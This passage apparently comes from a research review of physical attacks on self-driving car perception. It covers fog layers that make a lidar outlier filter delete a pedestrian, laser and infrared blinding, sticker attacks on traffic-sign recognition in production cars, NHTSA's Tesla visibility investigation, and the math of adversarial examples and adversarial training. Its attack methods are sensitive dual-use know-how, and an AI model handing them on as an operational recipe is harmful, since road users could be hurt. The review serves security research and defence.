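### Nothing recorded beyond 30 metres

The group then added physical experiments. In *Adversarial Attack with Artificial Fog on LiDAR Pre-Processing Filters in Autonomous Driving*, a Japanese conference paper from that October, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2024) reported that the attack succeeded in 100% of simulated trials. The car barely slowed down and hit the obstacle at an average of 37.1 km/h. The abstract doesn't give the number of trials, so the 100% could be based on only a few.

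The speed at collision is more informative than the rate. If the car approached at 40 km/h, as in most of the poster's trials, it had lost less than 3 km/h by the collision. Firm braking would slow it by that much in about one and a half metres. In the poster's trials, by contrast, the car had slowed for the distant fog before speeding up again.

According to the paper, the car barely braked because it had no obstacle to react to in either stage of the attack. At long range, distance and fog weaken the laser light so much that the lidar can't measure the object at all. At short range, the lidar records points again, but the noise filter deletes them.

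The physical tests confirmed the first stage. When the vehicle was 30 metres or more from the obstacle, the lidar recorded neither the fog nor the object behind it. Fog that begins tens of metres away returns a much weaker echo than fog near the sensor, and that echo may be too faint for the lidar to accept. Natural fog often fills a point cloud with false returns because it begins right at the sensor, where the pulse is strongest.

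At 40 km/h, a blind zone beyond 30 metres is not enough to cause a collision. With the same reaction time and braking as in the 20 km/h estimate, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so it could detect the obstacle at 29 metres and still stop in time. At 60 km/h it needs about 31 metres, so the blind zone alone would be just enough to make it stop too late. For slower cars, the danger depends on the second stage, which the main physical result does not cover. In that stage, the filter has to keep deleting points until the car is too close to stop.

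Two more versions followed. The first, *Adversarial Fog*, was the group's paper for the computer security conference AsiaCCS, whose *Awards* (2025) lists it as one of the two best papers of the main programme. The second, described in Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*, is an extended version for the September 2026 volume of the Journal of Information Processing. It includes physical tests with several lidar models and an analysis of how the surroundings and the attack's settings affect the outcome.

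Testing more models fills a gap, because the poster's simulation used only the VLP-32C, an older lidar. Lidars differ in how faint an echo they accept and which echo they keep, and both affect how a thin layer of fog appears in the point cloud. The journal version also studies how the car tries to avoid the obstacle after detecting it, which matters because a late detection leads to a collision only if the car has too little room to stop or steer around the pedestrian.

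### Defences against the attack

The poster suggests better outlier filters, other sensors, and the use of echo strength, but tests none of them. Tanaka and colleagues evaluated defences in the October 2024 paper, but its abstract gives no results for them. The journal version also covers defences. The evidence that the attack works in simulation is much more specific than the evidence on how to stop it, though the physics indicates which defences are promising.

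Radar is the strongest candidate among the other sensors, because its waves pass through fog with hardly any loss. The poster also mentions thermal cameras, which record the heat a body gives off, but their advantage is less certain. They typically work at wavelengths around a hundredth of a millimetre, which is within the range of fog droplet sizes, so dense fog with large droplets can block their view too. They do better when the droplets are much smaller than the wavelength.

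Echo strength could help distinguish fog from solid objects, since a thin layer of droplets usually reflects less light than a person does. But the fog also weakens the pedestrian's echo, and dark clothing would weaken it further, so a filter that removes fog by deleting faint points could also delete the pedestrian.

A better filter might use several echoes from the same pulse, discarding one from a droplet and keeping a later one from the pedestrian. Autoware Foundation's *outlier_filter* listed a filter of this type for rain and fog as under development in 2024, and *Enhancing LiDAR Performance under Fog with Adaptive Multi-Echo and Feature-Based Filtering* (2026) takes a similar approach. In the invented example, this could restore the pedestrian's points at 8 metres wherever the pulse got through the layers.

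Using extra echoes does not fully solve the problem, even in ordinary fog. Hahner and colleagues found many false points in dense fog when the lidar reported only the last echo, which should come from the most distant surface. Filters also cannot restore an object that returned no measurable echo, as happened beyond 30 metres in the physical tests.

The car could also treat the deleted points as a warning. A few are normal, but hundreds in the lane ahead suggest that something is interfering with the lidar, and the car could slow down even though it has detected no obstacle. Autoware's ring filter already has an optional function that could provide part of this warning. It sorts the deleted points into a grid of directions, 128 cells high and 36 wide, counts how many cells contain more than a couple of points, and divides by the total to produce a "visibility score".

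At the default settings, this score would be a weak defence. It covers the full circle around the car, so fog that fills a 20-degree sector ahead could affect at most 2 of the 36 columns, or under 6% of the cells. Users can narrow the angle to the road in front, so that the fog affects a larger share of the cells. The default range is 12 metres, but a car at 40 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop, so a warning would come too late unless users extended the range.

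## Tests and incidents involving cars in service

Most of the cars, sensors and driving programs in these experiments were research equipment. Much less is known about cars that people buy or hail. The evidence on those comes from a few experiments on production cars and from accidental crashes.

### What an error needs to reach the brakes or steering

Zhang and colleagues, in their review of 121 papers, traced how each kind of attack could get from the sensor to the car's behaviour. They drew a graph for each one and noted what must be true at every step. For lidar and laser attacks, the main conditions are:

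| Outcome | Conditions in the review |
|---|---|
| The car brakes for a false obstacle | The false lidar data outweigh the other sensors, and the obstacle appears close to a moving car in several frames |
| The car hits a hidden obstacle | The false lidar data outweigh the other sensors, and an obstacle close to a moving car stays hidden in practically every frame |
| The car leaves the road because of a false position | The position error persists from frame to frame and is large enough to matter |
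| The car runs a red light | The software keeps misreading the light while the car is approaching it |

The review counts an attack as continuous only if it works in at least 90% of frames. Below that rate, an attacker who wants to create a fake object can still benefit from the tracker, which fills the gaps between detections. An attacker who wants to mislead the tracker or the prediction module about where an object is going must also change the false data over time.

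In a 60 km/h track test by Sato's group, the attack met the 90% condition against one lidar until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. The detector used no other sensors, so the test did not show whether the attack could also meet the fusion condition.

These conditions are expert judgements. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences, and 15 other researchers gave feedback. The 90% threshold is a rule of thumb, and a car could crash after an attack that does not meet it. Zhang and colleagues also left out systems in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Tesla describes recent versions of its driving software this way, so the conditions may not apply to the cars with the most public crash data.

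### Stop signs and speed limits in four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks work on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to keep them from detecting traffic signs. The attacks used printed stickers rather than light, but the results are relevant to any attack on a sign.

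The researchers say they tested four of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which four, to protect the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both.

The attacks were black-box because the cars' own software is secret. The researchers rebuilt three attacks from earlier papers and designed the stickers against two public detectors. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. The team tried each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector three times.

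| Attack | Success on other software, from the original papers | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks also ranked differently than in those papers. FTE had the best published results and had fooled an unnamed production car in its own paper, but it fooled none of these four cars.

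Each combination had only three runs, and three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 71%. But the 28 combinations together failed in all 84 runs, which makes a high success rate across these cars very unlikely.

### Signs the car remembers

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that many cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

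An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability p each time, then

chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time keeps it hidden all ten times in 35% of approaches, while an attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 65%. These figures assume that detections are independent, which real ones are not, so they exaggerate the difference. When the researchers took the memory into account in evaluating earlier attacks, some published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

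However, memory can't explain all the failed attacks in the car park, since the car without memory resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably mattered at least as much.

A car's memory of road signs could either hinder a light attack or prolong its effect. The infrared laser tests with a moving car began 12 metres from the sign, and a production car might have stored the sign long before that. But a laser that produces a false sign for one second could affect a car after the beam stops, because one second was enough for three of these cars to remember a real sign.

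The study measured what appeared on the driver's display, so it doesn't show how a car would drive after missing a sign. Its claim to represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is also too strong. That figure includes sales from all five brands, although the researchers tested only four, and it assumes that one model represents everything a brand sells. If the untested car was the Toyota, the tested brands accounted for about 19%.

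### Light and production driver assistance

When Petit's group tested a Mobileye unit and Domeke's group tested OpenPilot, the software had no moving car to control.

In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel ran a test closer to ordinary driving. They showed projected images to a Tesla Model X with Autopilot, the company's basic driver assistance, switched on. The car slowed for an image of a pedestrian on the road. It also stopped for a stop sign that appeared for about half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen. Because the production software was controlling the car, the tests showed that such images could change how the car drove.

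Unlike a laser aimed into the lens, a projected image of a pedestrian leaves the camera working properly. The camera records a picture that is really on the road, where a passer-by could also see it. The test is good evidence that a brief false image can make a production car brake, but little evidence about whether a laser could blind a car travelling at speed.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

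The best-documented accidents in poor visibility also involve Tesla's cars. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

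| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to examine |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | FSD reacts wrongly to poor visibility | FSD fails to notice that its view is impaired and to warn the driver |

The wording of the suspected defect changed between the two stages. Cameras always see less in fog, and NHTSA is now asking whether the software detects this early enough for a person to take over. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the reduced visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's files showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

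The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. By the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description. If the technique gives the neural network raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail that the processing would discard, but it would not help where the pixels were already saturated.

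In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far the cameras can detect and identify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many seconds pass between the first sign of trouble, the alert and the moment the software gives up control. An outsider would need the same figures to estimate the effect of a deliberate attack. The reply was due on 12 August.

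NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It asks what the company did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. Tanaka's group faced the same trade-off when they raised the thresholds of Autoware's outlier filter so that it would ignore a butterfly.

NHTSA also questions what Tesla tells its customers, including the company's post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe this have less reason to take over when they can't see the road. The agency thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that they needed to intervene.

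### How far the crash data go

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate, because many of those cars rarely or never use FSD, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles they drive with it in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD switched on, but not for mileage by weather. The count may also be too low; Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

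The public can't check much of this. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the investigation page held 55 documents, nearly all of them blacked out or containing Tesla's requests to black them out. NHTSA considers one of Tesla's submissions, titled "Radar Saves Us", particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for everything related to it, but the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

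The engineering analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). By July, NHTSA had published no documents establishing a defect or ordering a recall over visibility.

The same article describes a crash whose cause is hard to determine. Shortly before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Flares and flashing emergency lights marked the scene. Such lights can interfere with cameras, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that the lights had affected it.

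These crashes show how a car responds when its cameras can't see, although none was caused by an attack. If the car's software fails to detect that the sun has blinded a camera, there is little reason to expect it to detect a lamp doing the same. This weakens the common argument that blinding a camera is a minor threat because the car will detect the problem and slow down.

### Robotaxis that stop in fog

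A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it must respond safely on its own. In April 2023, dense fog caused several driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to stop on a residential street in San Francisco. The cars, which use lidar and radar as well as cameras, blocked traffic but did not hit anything.

For a pedestrian, a stopped car is a much better outcome than the Tesla crashes, but it is a nuisance for the operator and might be what an attacker wants. The attacker may not need carefully spaced layers of fog that deceive a filter, since a robotaxi may stop for an ordinary cloud. One incident doesn't show how reliably Waymo's cars stop, how dense the fog has to be, or how later software behaves. Natural fog also surrounds a car and builds up over minutes, while a cloud from a machine could appear a few metres ahead.

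### A fog and water test on video

In March 2025, Mark Rober, an American engineer who makes popular science videos, published an informal comparison of a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot and a Lexus fitted with a lidar made by Luminar. The test was whether each car would stop for a child-sized dummy. The Tesla hit the dummy in artificial fog and again behind a heavy spray of water, while the Lexus stopped both times. In the best-known scene, the Tesla also drove through a wall painted to look like the road beyond it.

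Viewers objected that Rober had used Autopilot, not the more advanced FSD, and that Luminar, which had supplied the other car, stood to gain from the result. Rober said that the company had not paid him. In the footage of the painted wall, Autopilot also appeared to switch off just before the impact, so some viewers argued that it wasn't driving when the car hit the wall.

The last objection is the weakest, because NHTSA's investigation counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. It does so because a driver who is handed control a fraction of a second before a collision has no time to act. The choice of software matters more. When another video-maker later repeated the wall test with FSD, an older Tesla failed to stop, but a newer one with more recent hardware stopped. This shows that results for one Tesla may not apply to another, though it is not direct evidence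 about fog or water.

In the fog and water scenes, the lidar car may have stopped for the fog or water itself, so stopping doesn't prove it detected the dummy. A fair test would repeat each run many times, including runs with fog or water but no dummy.

Rober's video shows that, in the conditions he set up, one camera-based system could drive into a dummy hidden by fog or water. The video doesn't include an attack success rate or a measurement of visibility, so its result can't be compared with results from simulated fog.

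### Deliberate attacks on public roads

The laser and fog attacks described so far were all experiments by researchers. NHTSA's published summaries attribute the Tesla crashes to ordinary conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust, and mention no deliberate interference. But the summaries are not a record of attacks, so they can't establish whether anyone has maliciously used a laser or artificial fog against an automated car in traffic.

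An attack could easily escape notice in such data. The agency's definition of reduced visibility covers "airborne obscurants or light sources" that stop the software from recognising objects or the road, which could include fog machines and lasers as well as weather. A laser beam leaves no physical trace at the roadside, and a white patch in the recorded video might look like the sun. If the laser were infrared, witnesses would not see it. To identify an attack, an investigator would have to suspect one and compare the video with the sun's position, the weather and data from other sensors. If Tesla had trouble identifying ordinary crashes in glare and fog, a rare malicious one would be even harder to identify.

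People have interfered with robotaxis by simpler means, which cost far less than a lidar spoofer and require no aiming. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters found that they could immobilise a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet.

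## How light and fog attacks differ from digital adversarial examples

To make a digital adversarial example, an attacker computes a change to the data that makes a particular model fail, without doing anything on the road. At the other extreme, someone can stop a robotaxi with a traffic cone while knowing nothing about its software. Laser and fog attacks fall between these extremes, some close to one or the other.

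### The digital problem

The attacker has a picture x with the correct label y, and a model f that normally reads it correctly. In the standard formulation, which Yan and Yin set out in their review, they look for a change δ that solves

maximise, over δ, L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The limit ε stands in for the requirement that people not notice the change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead. Guesmi and Shafique give a version for point clouds, in which the attacker moves each point of an object by its own small vector and the objective includes a penalty for the movement.

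It is not obvious why tiny changes should matter at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

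shift in the score = ε × size of each weight × number of pixels = 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

No pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range, but a shift of 1 in the score may be enough to change the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times less.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but anyone who knows its parameters can calculate the gradient, which indicates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the signs:

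δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Every pixel moves by the full ε in the harmful direction. The calculation takes a single step, so it needs very little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph by no more than the smallest amount an 8-bit image can store, and the classifier GoogLeNet gave it a different label. They also altered handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the pixel range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. One network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, repeat the step many times and bring the changes back within the limit whenever they exceed it.

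The linear explanation of adversarial examples is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. This contradicts the explanation's main assumption, although the method still works.

### The environmental problem

Someone with a laser or a fog machine can't set individual pixels. They choose a few physical quantities, and the sensor turns these and the scene into data:

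maximise, over c, the average over t of L(f(S(scene, c, t)), y)

Here c is what the attacker controls, such as the angle of a beam or the density of fog, and t is what they don't, such as the car's distance and angle and the weather. S is the sensor and any processing before the model. Physics and the equipment limit c, so there is no ε.

The averaging over t comes from work on printed objects. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), early digital examples typically lost some of their effect when the image was rotated or shifted. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) addressed this with Expectation Over Transformation, which optimises one example for a range of viewpoints, and used it to make solid objects that fooled classifiers. Sato's group similarly averaged over changing views for their infrared patches.

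A good average can conceal a failure at one particular distance. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) found that some transformations still defeated examples optimised in this way. Its alternative is to prepare for the least favourable conditions:

maximise, over c, the minimum over t of L(f(S(scene, c, t)), y)

An attacker who has to hide something throughout a car's approach needs an attack that works over a range of distances. One infrared patch hid a stop sign from 6 metres away but not from 5 or 7 metres.

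The attacker also has very few numbers to choose. Duan's laser beam had five, the infrared patch four, and the search for false lidar points by Cao's group three. The linear example gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a beam brightens 400 of the 10,000 pixels by 0.5, which is fifty times the digital limit. If the weights under the beam are positive and negative at random, the score typically shifts by 0.5 × 0.01 × √400 = 0.1, a tenth of what the nearly invisible digital change achieved. If the beam falls where all the weights have the same sign, the shift is 2. Searching for the best position is therefore worthwhile even with only a few numbers to adjust. (The sum leaves out saturation.)

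### Access, precision and transfer

The table describes typical cases. The right-hand column covers everything from a lamp to a computed laser pattern, so its entries are broader.

| | Digital adversarial example | Light or fog attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Data inside the computer, and usually the model's parameters or scores | A line of sight to the sensor or sign, or a place to release fog; sometimes a similar model to practise on |
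| Size of change | At most ε per pixel | Up to a white picture or an empty point cloud |
| Precision | Every pixel or point separately | Usually a handful of physical quantities |
| Repeatability | The same file gives the same result | Varies with aim, distance, daylight and wind |
| Visibility to people | Often none | From none (infrared) to obvious (a bank of fog) |
| Cost | Computing time, plus the cost of getting access | From a cheap lamp to specialised laser equipment |
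| Transfer between models | Partial | High if the sensor loses the data, often low for computed patterns |
| Stage that fails | The neural network | The sensor, the outlier filter, sensor fusion or the neural network |

The main weakness of a digital attack is that the attacker needs access to the camera's image inside the car's computer. An attacker with that access may also be able to change the list of detected objects or the command to the brakes, which would be simpler and more reliable. Digital examples are probably more useful for finding a model's weaknesses than for attacking a car on the road.

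*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) points out that a physical attack can be perceptible, because a person still reads the picture correctly while the model gets it wrong. It cites a patch attack that reduced a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% by altering a 42 × 42 pixel square in a 299 × 299 picture. The attack changed about 2% of the picture's area, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, and is more like a laser spot than a faint change to every pixel.

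Goodfellow and colleagues argue that digital adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn similar weights. The examples are less effective after transfer, however. Those computed on one version of their digit network fooled another version 40.9% of the time. Blinding a camera transfers much better between models because every model receives the same white picture. It may not transfer between cameras, since an infrared lamp that works on one is useless against another with an infrared filter. Computed light patterns have to suit both the sensor and the model, which may be why they often fail on new software. For example, the optimised lidar patterns that fooled Apollo did not fool other detectors.

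### Attacks that fit neither column

L-HAWK is nearly a digital adversarial example, since its designers computed the printed patch with full knowledge of the network. Optimised lidar injection also used this white-box access, while Duan's beam and the infrared patches needed only confidence scores from a similar model. An attacker needs no model to flood a lidar with pulses, blind a camera or release dense fog.

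The attack with thin layers of fog is harder to classify. It involves no neural network, but it depends on an exact rule in the outlier filter. An attacker who adjusts the layers to suit that rule is optimising against software, much as Duan's group did.

Digital attacks can also simulate weather. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, took programs that normally draw random fog and snow and optimised their settings to fool a classifier. Random fog and snow hardly affected the classifier, but the optimised versions produced confident errors, and light optimised snow did more harm than heavy random snow.

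*Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) uses more realistic weather to attack optical flow software, which estimates how each part of a scene moves between two frames. The attack places thousands of particles in a three-dimensional scene, where they pass behind objects and move consistently between frames. It then adjusts their position, colour and transparency to make the motion estimate less accurate. The result looks the same as ordinary simulated weather. Although the particles can look like snow, the attack remains digital because nobody can arrange 3,000 real snowflakes.

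### Training against small changes

The best-known defence against digital examples is adversarial training, which solves two problems at once:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average over the training pictures of (the maximum, over δ, of L(f(x + δ), y))

For each picture, the program searches for the most harmful change δ within the limit, then adjusts the model to classify the altered picture correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies alternating these steps with a classic optimisation theorem that holds for smooth functions.

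An early version of adversarial training reduced the digit network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, because random changes seldom line up with the network's weights. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for the two kinds of noise tested.

Adversarial training prepares a model for pixel changes within ε, and fog far exceeds any usual limit. In the earlier example with 50 metres' visibility, fog raised a pedestrian's brightness from 50 to 175 on a scale of 0 to 255. A common limit in research is 8 on that scale, so the fog changed those pixels by about sixteen times the limit. Certified defences also don't cover disturbances that exceed their stated limit.

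The training can even make fog more harmful. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, with simulated fog at five levels of severity (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019). Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues ran the same test on a classifier trained differently, with random noise that statistically resembled fog (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019). The table gives the percentage of photographs that each classifier labelled correctly.

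| Fog level | Ford: ordinary training | Ford: adversarial training | Yin: ordinary training | Yin: fog-like noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 84.7% | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 79.2% | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 68.4% | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 44.2% | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues explain the effect of adversarial training by separating a picture into fine detail and broad variations in brightness. The small changes that fool an ordinary network are mostly fine detail. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad variations, which fog alters most. The same training helped against noise and blur, and raised average accuracy over all the disturbances in Ford's test from 76.3% to 80.9%, though such an average can rise even when accuracy in fog falls sharply.

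This explanation does not fully account for their own experiment, in which training on fog-like noise made results in fog much worse, even though the noise had the same balance of fine and broad variation as the fog. One possible reason is that fog also reduces the contrast of the scene behind it, while adding noise does not.

Adversarial training can give some protection against unfamiliar disturbances in general. Kang and colleagues scored networks by their accuracy under an attack relative to that of networks trained on that attack, with 100 meaning equal accuracy. Across six kinds of attack not seen in training, including optimised fog and snow, adversarial training with a small limit on pixel changes raised the average score from 14.0 to 42.3. With a limit eight times as large, the score against small pixel changes rose further, from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average for unfamiliar attacks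 fell to 31.8 because the networks had specialised in the attack they were trained on.

Schmalfuss and colleagues found a similar result for optical flow. Adding 3,000 random white particles changed the estimates of FlowNetCRobust, a network designed to resist attacks, by an average of 10.3 pixels. It changed the estimates of FlowFormer, a more accurate network not designed to resist attacks, by an average of 3.3 pixels.

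Retraining the neural network cannot restore a pedestrian's lidar points if a laser attack or the outlier filter has removed them before the data reaches the network.

### Training on the disturbance itself

Adversarial training works better when the training examples resemble the attack. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) found that training with small pixel changes had limited effect against three well-known physical attacks. Classifiers trained instead on pictures with a computed pattern in a small rectangle resisted those attacks well. The rectangle is a reasonable model of a sticker, and perhaps of an infrared patch, but not of fog.

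Training on random, unoptimised examples can also help. Schmalfuss and colleagues trained optical-flow networks with random simulated snow, which made them more robust to weather with almost no overhead. Duan's group had some success training with random laser beams. It is doubtful whether training on computed fog helps in real fog, given Mohamed and Huang's poor results on real photographs.

Training on one physical attack may weaken a model against other attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a stop-sign detector on pictures altered by RP2, a sticker attack. The detector then scored 40.8% against the fast gradient sign method, down from 72.7% before the training.

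Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results, but it made some distance estimates worse. Chen and colleagues also altered the pixels of the car ahead in recorded videos and ran OpenPilot's network on them to estimate its distance. For cars within 20 metres, training on the mixture reduced the average error under the strongest attack from 34.45 metres to 5.84. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, it increased the average error under plain random noise from 0.14 metres to 43.

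Training a model to resist new attacks later is also difficult. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) show in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that a model that learns to resist a new attack tends to lose some of its resistance to earlier ones. They reduced this loss by penalising the model whenever an attack moved its raw output scores far from their normal values. They tested the method on image classifiers, not on driving software.

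### Whether plain fog or glare is adversarial

Researchers use the word "adversarial" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call random noise one of the simplest adversarial methods, although they acknowledge that it is not optimised against the model. Yan and Yin include ImageNet-C in their table of classical attacks, although it is a set of images with computer-generated fog, blur, noise and similar disturbances that do not target a particular model.

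Ford and colleagues supply the best theoretical argument for treating the two together. For a linear classifier that sees a picture with random noise added,

distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the share of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a small colour picture made up of 3,072 numbers, the noise itself typically moves the picture by 5.54. So a classifier that fails on one noisy picture in a hundred must also fail on some picture more than twenty times closer to the original. The neural networks they tested followed this relation fairly well. On this view, adversarial examples and ordinary errors in noise have the same cause, and a model that makes mistakes in everyday disturbances can't be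 secure against an attacker.

The argument is weakest for fog because it applies to random noise. The researchers found in their own tests that a model can become more resistant to small changes while becoming less accurate in fog. They also use the term "adversarial example" only for misclassified images that are close to the original, and dense fog changes an image too much to qualify.

On the narrower view, which follows the definition by Goodfellow and colleagues, an adversarial example is a worst case that someone has deliberately searched for. Kang and colleagues likewise distinguish optimised fog from random fog. In the distance tests with OpenPilot's network, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 metres for nearby cars, about a hundredth of the error from the strongest attack. But random noise did more harm on stop signs, where it reduced the detector's score to 70.5%, while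 the attack that was most effective in the distance tests left it at 95.1%.

Another objection to calling dense fog adversarial is that Kang's definition requires the correct answer to stay the same for a person looking at the scene. If fog hides a pedestrian from people as well as from the camera, the model has not made a mistake that a person would have avoided. Thin layers of fog would meet the requirement if a driver could see through them but they made a lidar's filter delete the pedestrian.

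Someone who deliberately blinds a camera is attacking the car even if they haven't optimised anything, and the term "environmental attack" covers that case without implying a search for the worst one. Confusing intent with optimisation can mislead anyone who reads a safety test. If one cloud in a hundred hides a pedestrian, a test with random clouds gives a failure rate of 1%, but an attacker who could reproduce that cloud would succeed every time. An attacker using a fog machine outdoors probably couldn't, so the average failure rate may be a fair estimate of the risk. A laser pattern is much easier to repeat, so the worst case is a better guide for laser attacks.

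## Which software fixes fail, and which defences work

Retraining a neural network does little against most light and fog attacks, because they do their harm before the network receives any data. Other software fixes can counter some of these attacks, depending on whether the attack destroys information about the scene, forges it, or causes the car's own software to discard it.

| Effect on the information | Examples | What software can do | Cost or limit |
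|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | A saturated camera pixel; an echo too faint for the lidar to register | Rely on earlier frames, a map or other sensors | Earlier frames go out of date, and other sensors may fail too |
| Forged | Injected lidar points; a red light tinted green | Check the data against other data | False alarms |
| Discarded | A pedestrian's points deleted by an outlier filter; a true echo passed over for a stronger pulse | Change the rule so that the data survive | More noise reaches the rest of the software |

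Some attacks have more than one of these effects. A flood of laser pulses gives the lidar false distances and makes it discard the true echoes, which are often still in the received signal. In the fog experiments by Tanaka's group, better software could have kept the nearby points that the outlier filter deleted, but not the distant ones that the lidar never recorded.

### What no program can restore

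Suppose a laser adds 400 units of light to a camera pixel that would otherwise receive 50 from a pedestrian or 150 from the wall behind. The totals are 450 and 550, but the camera stores both as 255, its maximum value. If the whole area around the pedestrian is saturated, the software receives the same picture whether or not anyone is there, so its answer will be wrong in one of the two cases. A more advanced network could fill the white area with something plausible, but it could not determine from the picture whether a pedestrian was there.

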